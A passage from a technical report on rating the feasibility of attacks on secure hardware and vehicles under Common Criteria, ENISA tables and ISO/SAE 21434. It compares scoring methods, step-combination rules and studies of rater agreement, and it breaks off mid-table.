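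Even the exploitation score combines one-time and recurring requirements. An attacker can buy a laser workstation once and use it on many chips, but needs time for each chip. Similarly, AI help with discovery could save one group effort once, while help with following a known method could save effort for every new attacker.

ENISA gives no points for exploitation if the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, because the script already contains the key. Identification alone would have to reach 31 points for the card to pass at AVA_VAN.5. Leaving aside special samples and packages, the highest scores for the other five factors add up to only 32.

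### Devices with security boxes

A separate table applies to devices whose casing protects the electronics inside, such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) gives these points for identification and exploitation:

| Factor | Identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, up to a day 1/2, up to a week 2/3, up to a month 3/4, longer 5/7 |
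| Specialist expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 1/1, expert 2/3, multiple experts 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 3/4 |
| Samples | Non-functional 1/1, functional 2/2, fully operational 4/4 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0/0, easy (under an hour) 1/1, moderate (under a day) 2/3, difficult (a week or more) 4/5 |

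Here the points for samples depend on how fully the device works. Evaluators multiply them by 1.5 for two devices, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more. The window of opportunity remains a factor, and expertise counts for less than with smartcards. The bands also differ. Basic starts at 14 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16, Moderate at 25 and High at 35.

The ratings in ENISA's laser example would produce a different total in this table. With one fully operational device in each phase and unlimited access, identification would score 3 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 11 and exploitation 3 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. The total of 23 is Enhanced-Basic, while the smartcard table gives 18, which is Basic, so a total can be interpreted only with the table that produced it.

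For attacks with several steps, evaluators can add up the time each step takes, but they must rate the other factors for the attack as a whole. ENISA forbids scoring each step separately and adding the scores, because this would count the same tools and expertise several times.

### Connected devices and attacks in several steps

GlobalPlatform, an industry organisation that sets standards for secure chips and devices, also uses the smartcard table. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs its group of attack experts, argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that people apply the method to products it was never meant for because few accepted alternatives exist. The method concentrates on physical attacks, which suits smartcards because their software is fairly simple. Phones and other connected devices run far more software, and remote attacks on them are generally a greater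 concern. The number of samples and the difficulty of removing a package are hardly relevant to a remote attacker.

The damage from a stolen key differs too. Smartcards often protect keys that many cards share, so the theft of one key can be catastrophic for the whole class of cards. A phone typically has its own key, so a stolen key compromises only that phone unless the attacker also finds an easy way to get other phones' keys.

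O'Donoghue also objects that the method hardly accounts for attacks with several parts. His example, an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, combined four vulnerabilities. He rates each at only 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert, one sample, standard equipment and up to a week or a month. These inputs give 8 or 9 points in the current EUCC table, so his range is approximate.

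He leaves the rating of the combined attack open. The table below works it out with the EUCC points, for identification only:

| Method | Up to a week per vulnerability | Up to a month per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerability alone | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| All four rated as one attack | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 |
| Four separate scores added | 4 × 8 = 32 | 4 × 9 = 36 |

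Suppose a layman with a PC can repeat the attack within a day, which adds 5 points for exploitation. Rated as one attack, it scores 14 or 16, so the phone resists a Basic attacker at best. If the separate scores were added instead, the phone would resist even a High attacker. The choice of method matters more here than any disagreement about a single factor.

ENISA's rule makes sense for skill and equipment, because the same expert can use the same PC for all four vulnerabilities. But it adds only 1 or 2 points for finding the other three. That seems too little, because O'Donoghue observes that successful remote attacks of this kind are rare and that almost all of them need several vulnerabilities. Most vulnerabilities turn out to be useless to an attacker, so the search includes many dead ends. Evaluators can count the time spent on these, but the points for time stop rising after four months.

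Arm's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2022) has its own rating table and a section on combining attacks. GlobalPlatform published a guide with the same title in December 2025. O'Donoghue's group is working on ratings for software attacks. It is considering whether to separate general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular product, and whether to count conditions such as a victim having to open a file. Its list of topics also includes agentic AI.

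A rating for software attacks would also have to account for the number of devices attacked. If a layman can compromise one phone in under an hour with a PC, exploitation scores 2 points, all for equipment. The score is the same for a program that does this to a million phones overnight.

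## Rating an attack path under ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers and their suppliers rate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434 to decide what to protect, whereas a smartcard laboratory rates an attack to decide whether a finished product passes. Automotive teams often rate attacks before the product exists, and they may have to compare a hundred possible attacks on one design, most of which nobody has tried. The feasibility rating is one step in the standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and it affects the outcome only in combination with the damage the attack would do.

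### From assets to attack paths

A TARA examines an item, the set of components that together perform a function of the vehicle. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) uses the example of a headlamp system, taken from a draft of the standard. A control unit sends requests over the CAN bus, a network shared by the car's electronic units, to switch the lamp on or off. A gateway connects this network to the car's diagnostic connector and to a navigation unit with cellular and Bluetooth links.

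Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, describe seven steps, which the table applies to the headlamp.

| Step | What analysts do | Headlamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | List what has value and which of its properties need protection | The CAN bus, whose messages must stay accurate |
| Threat scenario identification | State how someone could compromise that property | An attacker sends a false lamp request |
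| Impact rating | Rate the damage that would follow | The lamp goes out during a night drive |
| Attack path analysis | Find the actions that would bring the threat about | Through the navigation unit, or through the diagnostic connector |
| Attack feasibility rating | Rate how easily an attacker could carry out each path | Very low, low, medium or high |
| Risk determination | Combine impact and feasibility | A value from 1 to 5 |
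| Risk treatment decision | Decide what to do about the risk | For example, make the lamp check who sent a request |

Analysts rate impact separately for safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Dantas and colleagues rate a headlamp that suddenly goes out at night as major for safety and operation, and negligible for money and privacy. They rate a headlamp that the driver can't switch on as only moderate for safety, presumably because the driver notices before setting off.

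The impact depends only on the damage, so a trivial attack can have a severe impact, and sophistication does not make a laboratory attack with expensive equipment more serious. ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario. One threat scenario can therefore have many attack paths, and each path gets its own feasibility rating.

### Three ways to rate feasibility

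The standard recommends basing the feasibility rating on one of three approaches. Its Annex G gives example scales for them, but the annex is informative, so companies can use other values.

The simplest approach rates feasibility by the attack vector alone, meaning where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent position (such as within radio range), low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

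Another approach borrows the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for grading security flaws. Analysts multiply weights for the attack vector (*V*), the complexity of the attack (*C*), the privileges the attacker needs (*P*) and whether a user has to take part (*U*):

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

A higher *E* means an easier attack. For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20 and the other weights are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so *E* can't exceed 0.91. The example scale rates any *E* up to 1.05 as very low (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). A physical attack therefore always gets the lowest rating under this approach too.

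| Where the attacker must be | Rating by attack vector | Highest possible CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 3.89 |
| Adjacent | Medium | 2.84 |
| Local | Low | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 0.91 |

The third approach adds up points for the same five factors as Common Criteria. Only this approach can distinguish an easy physical attack from a hard one. Breier and Hou give the example of a gateway with an open debug port, a connection that engineers use during development. Anyone who buys a spare unit can read out a secret key that all vehicles of that type share. The attack scores 3 points, which means high feasibility, while the other two approaches rate it very low.

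The approaches need different inputs, so they are probably useful in different situations. Analysts can rate the attack vector from the first sketch of the system, while CVSS suits a specific flaw whose conditions they already know. The point system requires more assumptions, such as how long the work takes, but it can account for how well the developer has protected the product. Breier and Hou recommend it for hardware attacks with serious consequences, even at companies that otherwise use one of the simpler approaches.

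### The automotive points

These are the example values in the car standard:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult or none 10 |
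| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

ISO/SAE 21434 takes its values from the general Common Criteria table, with "confidential" and "strictly confidential" in place of "sensitive" and "critical", but keeps only five of the ten steps for time. Under Common Criteria, an attack that takes six weeks gets 7 points for time, and one that takes three months gets 10. Under ISO/SAE 21434, both get 17. An attack that takes a few days more than a month therefore gets 13 more points than one that takes exactly a month.

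In the Common Criteria table, a window of opportunity rated "none" rules the attack out. The ISO/SAE 21434 table instead combines "difficult" and "none" into one level worth 10 points, which is not enough to lower the feasibility rating if the attack is otherwise easy.

| Total | Common Criteria band | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
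| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

ISO/SAE 21434 merges the two lowest Common Criteria bands into a single rating, high feasibility. In IPA's two examples, an expert adapts a public tool (12 points) and an experienced person uses a finished one (3 points). Both attacks rate as high, although a product vulnerable only to the first would pass an evaluation at EAL2 and a product vulnerable to the second would not. A large reduction in effort can therefore leave the rating unchanged within this range, but a single point can change it at 14, 20 or 25.

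Elapsed time is the only factor that can by itself bring an attack's feasibility rating below high. Strictly confidential knowledge adds only 11 points, so an attack that requires it still rates high if a layman with that knowledge could finish the attack in a day.

ISO/SAE 21434 also uses a single total for identification and exploitation, which smartcard evaluators rate separately. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and applying it. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to rate the person who invents the attack or someone who copies it.

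The analyst must also decide whose access to rate. Breier and Hou rate a hardware attack on the check a control unit performs at startup. For someone following a published procedure, they give 1 point for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The owner of the car has unlimited access, which adds no points, so the total is 11 and feasibility is high. A workshop has moderate access, which brings the total to 15, or medium feasibility. A stranger who would have to remove the unit and put it back unnoticed has difficult access, which brings the total to 21, or low feasibility.

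An owner who disables a speed limiter endangers others, so owners can be attackers too, though they are easy to overlook because few people want to harm their own car. An attacker can also practise on a spare unit from a scrapyard and, if all units contain the same secret, extract it from that unit instead of the victim's. Breier and Hou therefore base the rating on the widest access available to anyone who could cause the damage.

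They treat untested protection with similar caution. In one of their examples, an attacker tries to extract keys from a protected chip by measuring its power consumption. If the supplier provides a summary of an evaluation that covers this use of the chip, analysts can credit the chip with up to six months of resistance against an expert, and the attack scores 27, which means very low feasibility. Without that evidence, the attack on the same chip scores 8, which means high feasibility. IPA's rule of assuming the least favourable conditions has the same purpose, but here the caution affects the rating of a design that may not have been built yet.

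### Combining the steps of one path

An attack on a car often takes several steps, and its total rating depends on how analysts combine them. For example, an attacker might take over the headlamp system's navigation unit through its cellular link, get the gateway to pass on messages, and send a false lamp request at night. The ratings below are invented and based on each of the first two steps taking three weeks.

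| Factor | Take over the navigation unit | Get past the gateway | Send the false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 7 |

Each step alone would rate as high feasibility. To rate the whole path, analysts can take the highest value of each factor across the steps and add them, which gives 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14, or medium feasibility. Yang, Zhang and colleagues build this rule into DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models to draw up attack paths and rate their steps (*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*).

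When an attack takes several steps, Unger and colleagues instead add up the points for each factor and cap each sum at the highest value on that factor's scale. For the headlamp, time adds up to 8 and knowledge to 6. Expertise adds up to 15 but is capped at 8. With 1 point for access, the total is 8 + 8 + 6 + 1 = 23, or low feasibility. Without the cap, the total would be 30, or very low feasibility.

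Taking the highest level makes more sense for expertise and equipment, since the same expert and laptop serve for every step. Adding points also makes the result depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack, so two analysts who agree about the work could reach different totals if one describes it in three steps and the other in six. DefenseWeaver limits each step to a single operation, so adding points would make many of its longer paths look nearly impossible.

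Using the highest level among the steps works less well for time, because two three-week steps take six weeks unless two people can work on them at once. ENISA's rule for devices with security boxes is to add up the time but rate the other factors for the attack as a whole. This seems the most faithful way to describe the effort of the headlamp attack. But six weeks scores 17 points under ISO/SAE 21434, so the total becomes 17 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 27, which gives a feasibility rating of very low.

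This last result is largely due to the missing steps in the time scale. With the Common Criteria value of 7 for six weeks, the total would be 17, or medium. If each of the first two steps took two weeks, the whole attack would fit within a month and score 14. Analysts who add up time correctly can therefore still get a misleading rating near the one-month limit. They would do better to use the finer time scale, as the informative annex allows.

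### Choosing between several paths

Analysts also have to combine the ratings when several paths lead to the same threat. The standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating, because the easiest path determines how feasible the threat is.

Suppose an attacker could also plug a device into the headlamp system's diagnostic connector. This attack requires up to a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), restricted information about the messages (3), moderate access to the car (4) and standard equipment (0). The total of 11 means high feasibility. The threat therefore rates high whichever method the analysts used for the navigation path.

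Analysts must choose a whole path rather than the lowest score for each factor. The diagnostic path needs less time and expertise, and the navigation path needs less access. Combining the lowest scores from both would give 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, but no attacker could take that path.

Unger and colleagues give an example in which an attacker wants administrator rights on a computer. One path requires several steps to all succeed and scores 22, or low feasibility. The overall threat still rates high because other paths are easier.

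Breier and Hou offer a way to compare attack paths without using points. One path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and doesn't need a higher level on any factor. The open debug port dominates the more difficult methods of extracting the same key, so testing the chip against those methods is pointless until someone closes the port. The diagnostic path to the headlamp has a lower total than the navigation path but doesn't dominate it, because it needs better access. Its lower total depends on how many points are given for access relative to skill, while dominance would hold under any reasonable set of points.

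Published attacks suggest that simple paths deserve attention first. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on automotive components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and four attacked a cryptographic computation; one did both. They chose the studies deliberately and included only successful attacks, so the counts can't show how common each method is.

The highest-feasibility rule discards information. A threat with ten easy paths gets the same rating as a threat with one, even though closing one path would help only in the second case. So analysts have to rate the remaining paths again whenever they close the easiest one.

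### The risk matrix and treatment

The standard's example matrix combines the highest feasibility with the impact:

| Attack feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sudden loss of the headlamp has a major impact on safety. The diagnostic connector is the easiest path, so feasibility is high and the risk value is 4. If the gateway blocks lamp requests from the connector, the navigation path determines the risk. The risk value is then 3 if the analysts take the highest level of each factor, 2 if they add points with a limit, and 1 if they add the time and rate the rest as a whole.

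These differences can determine whether a company fixes the problem. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. Such a company would protect the navigation path under the first method but not the other two. The open debug port has a major impact, so its risk value is 4 with the point system and 1 with the attack-vector or CVSS approach. The company would therefore act on it only if it used the point system.

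In an example from Yang and colleagues, DefenseWeaver rated 101 threat scenarios for one vehicle network. Of these, 2 had a risk value of 5, 18 had 4, 17 had 3, 31 had 2 and 33 had 1. Yang and colleagues consider scenarios with a value of 3 or more worth checking in a penetration test, in which specialists try the attack themselves. The feasibility ratings help reduce the 101 scenarios to 37, but a scenario with a wrongly low rating would never reach the testers who could correct it.

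Companies can avoid a risk by removing its source, such as the navigation unit's connection to the lamp network. They can also reduce the risk with a protective measure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. If they share a risk, or retain it based on assumptions, they must record their reasons as a cybersecurity claim and may need to monitor whether the claim remains true.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a newer specification that Breier and Hou describe as under publication in 2026, covers assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. Targeted attack feasibility is the rating that an attack path should have once protective measures are in place. A target of "low or below" would require at least 20 points, so the navigation path, which has 14 points under the highest-level rule, would need 6 more. Analysts would still need a way to rate the path before and after the change, for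 which Breier and Hou use the example values in the 2021 edition.

### An attack with and without design data

Two attacks on a lane-keeping system show how needing less information can change an attack's rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates attackers who feed the system false position data so that it steers the car out of its lane. One attack needs confidential design data about the vehicle and its controller, while the other needs only recordings of the car's normal network traffic. Both caused almost the same departure from the lane and triggered few alarms, so both have a severe impact.

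| Factor | With design data | Without design data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 | 3 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| Attack feasibility | Low | High | Two levels |
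| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 2 |

According to ud din and Ahmed, removing the knowledge requirement reduces the total by 13 points. But only 7 of these points are for knowledge. The other 6 come from their judgement that the attack without design data also takes less time and skill. The following calculation starts from the version with design data and lowers the requirements separately:

| Requirement lowered | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
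|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Time only | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Expertise only | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Knowledge only | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Time and expertise | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Knowledge and either time or expertise | 11 | High | 5 |
| All three | 8 | High | 5 |

Making the design data public would therefore raise feasibility by one level. It would rise a second level only if the new method were also faster or easier. A model that supplies missing information may also save time or replace an expert, so an analyst estimating AI uplift would miss those effects by changing only the knowledge score. Lowering all three scores automatically would be the opposite mistake.

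The time and expertise ratings are open to question. Ud din and Ahmed rate the attack without design data as needing a week and a proficient attacker because it uses a standard statistical method on recorded data. They explain why the other attack needs confidential knowledge, but not why someone who already has that knowledge would need up to a month. If the month includes obtaining the data, the rating counts that difficulty twice, under time and under knowledge. If an expert with the data could finish in a week, that attack would score 18, or medium feasibility, and the difference between the two attacks would shrink to 10 points and one feasibility level.

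The effect on the car's overall risk is also less clear than it looks from the two ratings. Three much cruder attacks, such as sending random position values, score only 1 point each and also have a severe impact. If analysts treat these and the new attack as paths to the same threat, feasibility was already high and the risk value was already 5, so the new attack would not change either.

For ud din and Ahmed, the important difference is that monitoring systems detect the crude attacks. The best monitor flagged 66% to 100% of data samples during the crude attacks that pushed the car out of its lane, but at most 2.4% during the new attack. None of the five factors directly covers detection by monitoring systems. Window of opportunity concerns unnoticed access to the car, and both kinds of attack score 5 for it in the matrix.

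They propose multiplying the contribution of impact and feasibility by *E*, which here stands for the share of samples that the best monitor misses. With *I* and *F* as the standard's numerical values for impact and feasibility, the adjusted risk is

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*

The formula gives 4.91 for the attack without design data, 2.96 for the attack with it, and between 1.00 and 2.35 for the crude attacks in which the vehicle leaves the lane. The formula is the paper's own extension of the standard.

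The formula separates the attacks as intended, but it assumes that detecting an attack prevents the damage. In the simulation, the car left its lane during the crude attacks while the monitors were raising alarms. An alarm helps only if the car or driver can respond in time. The share of missed samples is also a poor measure of how much warning they get. The system takes a thousand samples per second, so a monitor that flags 66% of them would raise over 6,000 alarms during the 9.6-second attack, yet the formula treats the attack as 34% undetected.

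Analysts can account for monitoring without a new formula by defining the threat as an unnoticed departure from the lane. The crude attacks would then no longer be paths to that threat, and the new attack would raise the threat's risk value from 3 to 5. Analysts would still need a separate threat for departures that the monitors notice but nobody stops, and its risk value would remain 5 until the car can respond to the alarms.

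## How consistent and valid the ratings are

Another analyst could have rated ud din and Ahmed's attack with design data as medium instead of low just by allowing a week for it instead of a month. Such disagreements concern consistency, which is whether different raters give the same attack the same score. Validity is a separate question of whether the score reflects how hard the attack is.

Analysts can agree on a rating and still be wrong. If ten analysts all believe that extracting a key takes a purpose-built laboratory, they will all rate the attack as very hard, even if hobbyists do it with equipment costing a few hundred dollars. But if analysts give the same attack different scores, at least some of them must be wrong.

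### Disagreement between analysts

Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, describe their first months of applying ISO/SAE 21434 at a company that supplies carmakers directly. They say the standard does not yet deliver realistic and consistent feasibility ratings, and they propose more specific interpretations and further examples. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues found that the point system produces inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Greiner and colleagues modified the scales in response. Their paper is good evidence that the problem occurs, but it covers only one supplier and so gives little indication of the problem's size.

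Disagreement about access can shift the feasibility rating by two levels. Moderate access adds 4 points and difficult access adds 10, and this gap of 6 is as wide as the whole medium range, from 14 to 19. Suppose two analysts agree that an attack needs up to a week (1), a proficient attacker (3), confidential information (7) and specialised equipment (4). If one considers access moderate and the other considers it difficult, their totals are 19 (medium feasibility) and 25 (very low). With a severe impact, their risk values are 4 and 2 respectively.

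Analysts can differ this much without disagreeing about any fact if they imagine different attackers. Breier and Hou's ratings for an owner, a workshop and a stranger, who all follow a published procedure, belong to a larger comparison that adds the person who develops the attack:

| Attack | Developer, unlimited access | Follower who owns the car | Follower in a workshop | Follower who is a stranger |
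|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the power supply to get past an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic pulse during a startup or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack gets all four possible ratings on the same chip. For a major impact, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4. Breier and Hou's rule of assuming the widest access would remove this source of disagreement if analysts also rated a follower. Breier and Hou have not measured whether analysts agree more under their rules, and leave a study with independent teams to future work.

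### Different formulas and different tables

Companies also differ in how they calculate the score. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting report from their work as assessors at exida that organisations commonly use HEAVENS instead of the standard's point system. HEAVENS scores four of the five factors from 0 to 3 and leaves out elapsed time. To make the methods comparable, Röttgermann and colleagues set the missing points for time to half the sum of the points for the other four factors, then ran both methods on all 256 combinations of the four factors' levels.

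The paper reports that the point system and HEAVENS give the same feasibility in 189 of 256 combinations, with HEAVENS higher in 55 and lower in 12, and never by more than one level. The printed formula and tables don't produce these counts. For a layman with strictly confidential knowledge, bespoke equipment and unlimited access, the point system gives 11 + 7 + 9 = 27, including 9 for time, which is very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is medium, two levels away. With the printed formula, 150 combinations reach 25 points and so rate very low, but only 35 can fall in the lowest HEAVENS level, so at least 115 ratings must differ. The reported agreement presumably comes from some other calculation.

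Even a correct comparison of the two methods would not show whether people agree, because both methods received the same inputs. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to judge the four factors differently and say that no counting system can fix this. Their formula for time also removes information. For example, if a layman needs seven months to guess passwords with an ordinary PC, the attack gets 0 points for time instead of 19.

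Three papers on the car standard even print different points for elapsed time:

| Time needed | Breier and Hou | Abouelnaga and Jakobs | Röttgermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to a week | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to a month | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Up to six months | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Longer | 19 | 19 | 10 up to three years, then 19 |

An attack that takes an expert five months with specialised equipment, but needs no secrets or special access, gets 10 points for expertise and equipment. The papers add 17, 10 or 4 points for time, so the totals are 27, 20 and 14. The standard rates these as very low, low and medium feasibility. The 17 points match the Common Criteria value for six months. Analysts who learned the method from different papers would therefore rate this attack differently even if they agreed on every factor.

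### Measuring agreement

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, find that six of the seven steps in a TARA depend on expert opinion, and describe the experts' objectivity as a gap in the research. They propose an objectivity index, which is the mean of four scores between 0 and 1 that the experts give themselves for certainty, peer review, use of measurement tools and impartiality.

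The index is based on the experts' own assessment of their work. A team that feels certain and impartial, with no peer review and no tools, scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Benyahya and colleagues prioritize threats with a high index, so a dangerous threat moves down the list if the experts were unsure about it, even though their doubt is a reason to look at it again.

To measure consistency, several people have to rate the same attacks independently. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 threats to a protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. Its rubric combines CVSS with ten factors for AI agents and has no counterpart to elapsed time, so the results don't transfer to attack potential. The same study design would suit attack potential ratings, though.

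Eight people from universities and industry first practised on two examples. All eight then rated five of the threats, and four people rated each of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. They chose a level for each of 21 items without ever seeing a score. The researchers calculated the severity bands afterwards, so any disagreement came from the raters' judgements rather than the arithmetic.

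Pairs of raters put the same threat in the same band 92.3% of the time. But raters can often agree by chance if most threats fall in one band. If 90% of threats are medium, two raters who each assign medium at random in 90% of cases will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Its value was 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.520 to 0.978, which ranges from moderate to almost perfect agreement. Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance but is less affected when most threats fall in one band, was 0.984. Both measures give partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands.

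The raters also had an easier task than many automotive analysts, because the questionnaire fixed the system architecture for each threat. Researchers running a similar study of the five factors would have to tell raters who the attacker is and whether to rate discovering the attack or repeating it. They should report agreement on each factor, since two people can reach the same total with different factor ratings. None of the studies discussed here ran such a test of attack potential ratings, either in the car industry or under Common Criteria, although one may exist elsewhere.

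Estimating uplift would require rating an attack twice, once without the AI model and once with it. Disagreement between raters matters less if the same person gives both ratings. An analyst who is always strict about access might add 6 points to both, which wouldn't change the difference between them. But an error in only one rating, such as misjudging how long the attack takes with the AI model, would affect the estimate.

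### Comparing ratings with real attacks

A direct test of validity would compare scores with the effort attackers actually spent. None of the studies discussed here does this for a representative set of attacks, but some provide partial checks.

Breier and Hou point to ThreatSurf, a tool that builds attack paths from blocks with fixed ratings. It assumes that a hardware attack to extract firmware or protected keys needs bespoke equipment and difficult access, so it rates feasibility as very low for any product. Yet researchers copied the complete firmware of one instrument cluster in about three days by briefly disturbing its power supply some 300,000 times. Tools for this kind of attack start at tens of dollars. Someone repeating the attack with a spare unit would score 8 points on Breier and Hou's values, which means high feasibility.

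This shows that a fixed rating can be badly wrong for a weak product, but not that such ratings are usually wrong. Researchers seldom publish attacks that failed, so published attacks can reveal that analysts overestimated an attack's difficulty, but rarely that they underestimated it.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) compares ratings with how often attacks happen. Owners and garages reprogram engine control units to increase power or disable emission controls. The attack-vector approach rates the feasibility of this as low because it requires physical access, yet an industry report describes it as frequent. This is a fair objection to the rating, because an attack that many people manage can't require prohibitive effort. But a rare attack isn't necessarily difficult, since it may be rare only because nobody profits from it.

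The objection mainly concerns the attack-vector approach. Using the five factors, Breier and Hou give 11 points, or high feasibility, to an owner's attack on the password that protects an engine computer's software. Oberti and colleagues would instead adjust the standard's weights using the popularity of attacks on Twitter. When they limited the search to recent posts, the diagnostic connector replaced physical access as the most prominent route. Posts may reveal new methods early, but they also reflect how much people want the result of an attack, so a rating based on them mixes motive with effort.

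Other researchers question individual factors. According to Breier and Hou, Kamtam and colleagues found that the window of opportunity factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. An owner with a car in the garage and a hacker who can reach that car over the internet at any time may both get 0 points on this factor, although the hacker could reach many other cars too. Kamtam and colleagues estimate the window by simulation instead of expert judgement. This makes the estimate repeatable, but its validity depends on whether the simulation's assumptions match the access attackers really have.

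### Comparing attack potential with CVSS

Another way to check a score is to compare it with one from a different method. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency tried to derive the attack potential band from the CVSS exploitability score to save evaluators time. Under EUCC, a certificate holder should assess every new vulnerability that might apply to the product. Public databases added more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024, each with a CVSS score.

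The study used 20 vulnerabilities that the agency's own laboratory had discovered and scored. All 20 came from a single evaluator, because evaluators might interpret the factors differently. This precaution suggests that inconsistency is a practical concern in Common Criteria laboratories too.

Malacario and colleagues tried two straight lines, with *x* for exploitability and *y* for attack potential. The line that best fits the data is

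*y* = 15.28 − 2.49 × *x*

It never predicts the High band, because the lowest possible exploitability, 0.12, gives only about 15 points. The other line runs from 24 points at the lowest exploitability to 0 at the highest:

*y* = 24.77 − 6.37 × *x*

Each line put 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the right band. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The best-fit line also had an advantage because it was tested on the same data used to fit it. The other line overestimated attack potential in four cases and underestimated it in four. Overestimates are more dangerous because an evaluator might dismiss a flaw as residual when the relevant attacker could exploit it.

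Two differences help explain the poor match. Malacario and colleagues found no direct counterpart in CVSS to the window of opportunity, which depends on where the product will be used. The exploitability formula also leaves out whether a finished attack tool is available, even though IPA's two examples differ in this respect. CVSS records the maturity of attack tools in a separate group of metrics.

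The gap is clearest for hardware attacks. An attack through an open debug port has an exploitability of 0.91, which the second line converts to 19 points, while Breier and Hou give it 3. The Italian formula was not designed for car components, but the example shows how far the scores can differ when CVSS automatically lowers exploitability for attacks that need physical access.

Even a perfect match would show only that the scores agree, since CVSS doesn't measure attackers' effort directly either. In *An (Updated) Journey Through Attack Potential, CVSS Score And EPSS Score*, Santucci considers adding EPSS, which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability. Researchers can check EPSS predictions against observed attacks, but whether attackers exploit a vulnerability depends on their motives as well as the effort required.

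### Objections to adding the points

The levels of each factor are ranks. An expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, and a proficient attacker more than a layman, but this ranking doesn't establish that the two steps are equal, or that the step from layman to proficient equals the step from public to restricted information. The tables give each of these steps 3 points, and evaluators add the points as if they were quantities of the same thing.

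If only the order of the levels matters, any set of increasing points is as good as any other, and the choice can decide which of two attacks counts as harder. The following attacks take the same time and need only standard equipment:

| Requirement | Points in ISO/SAE 21434 | Points in HEAVENS |
|---|---|---|
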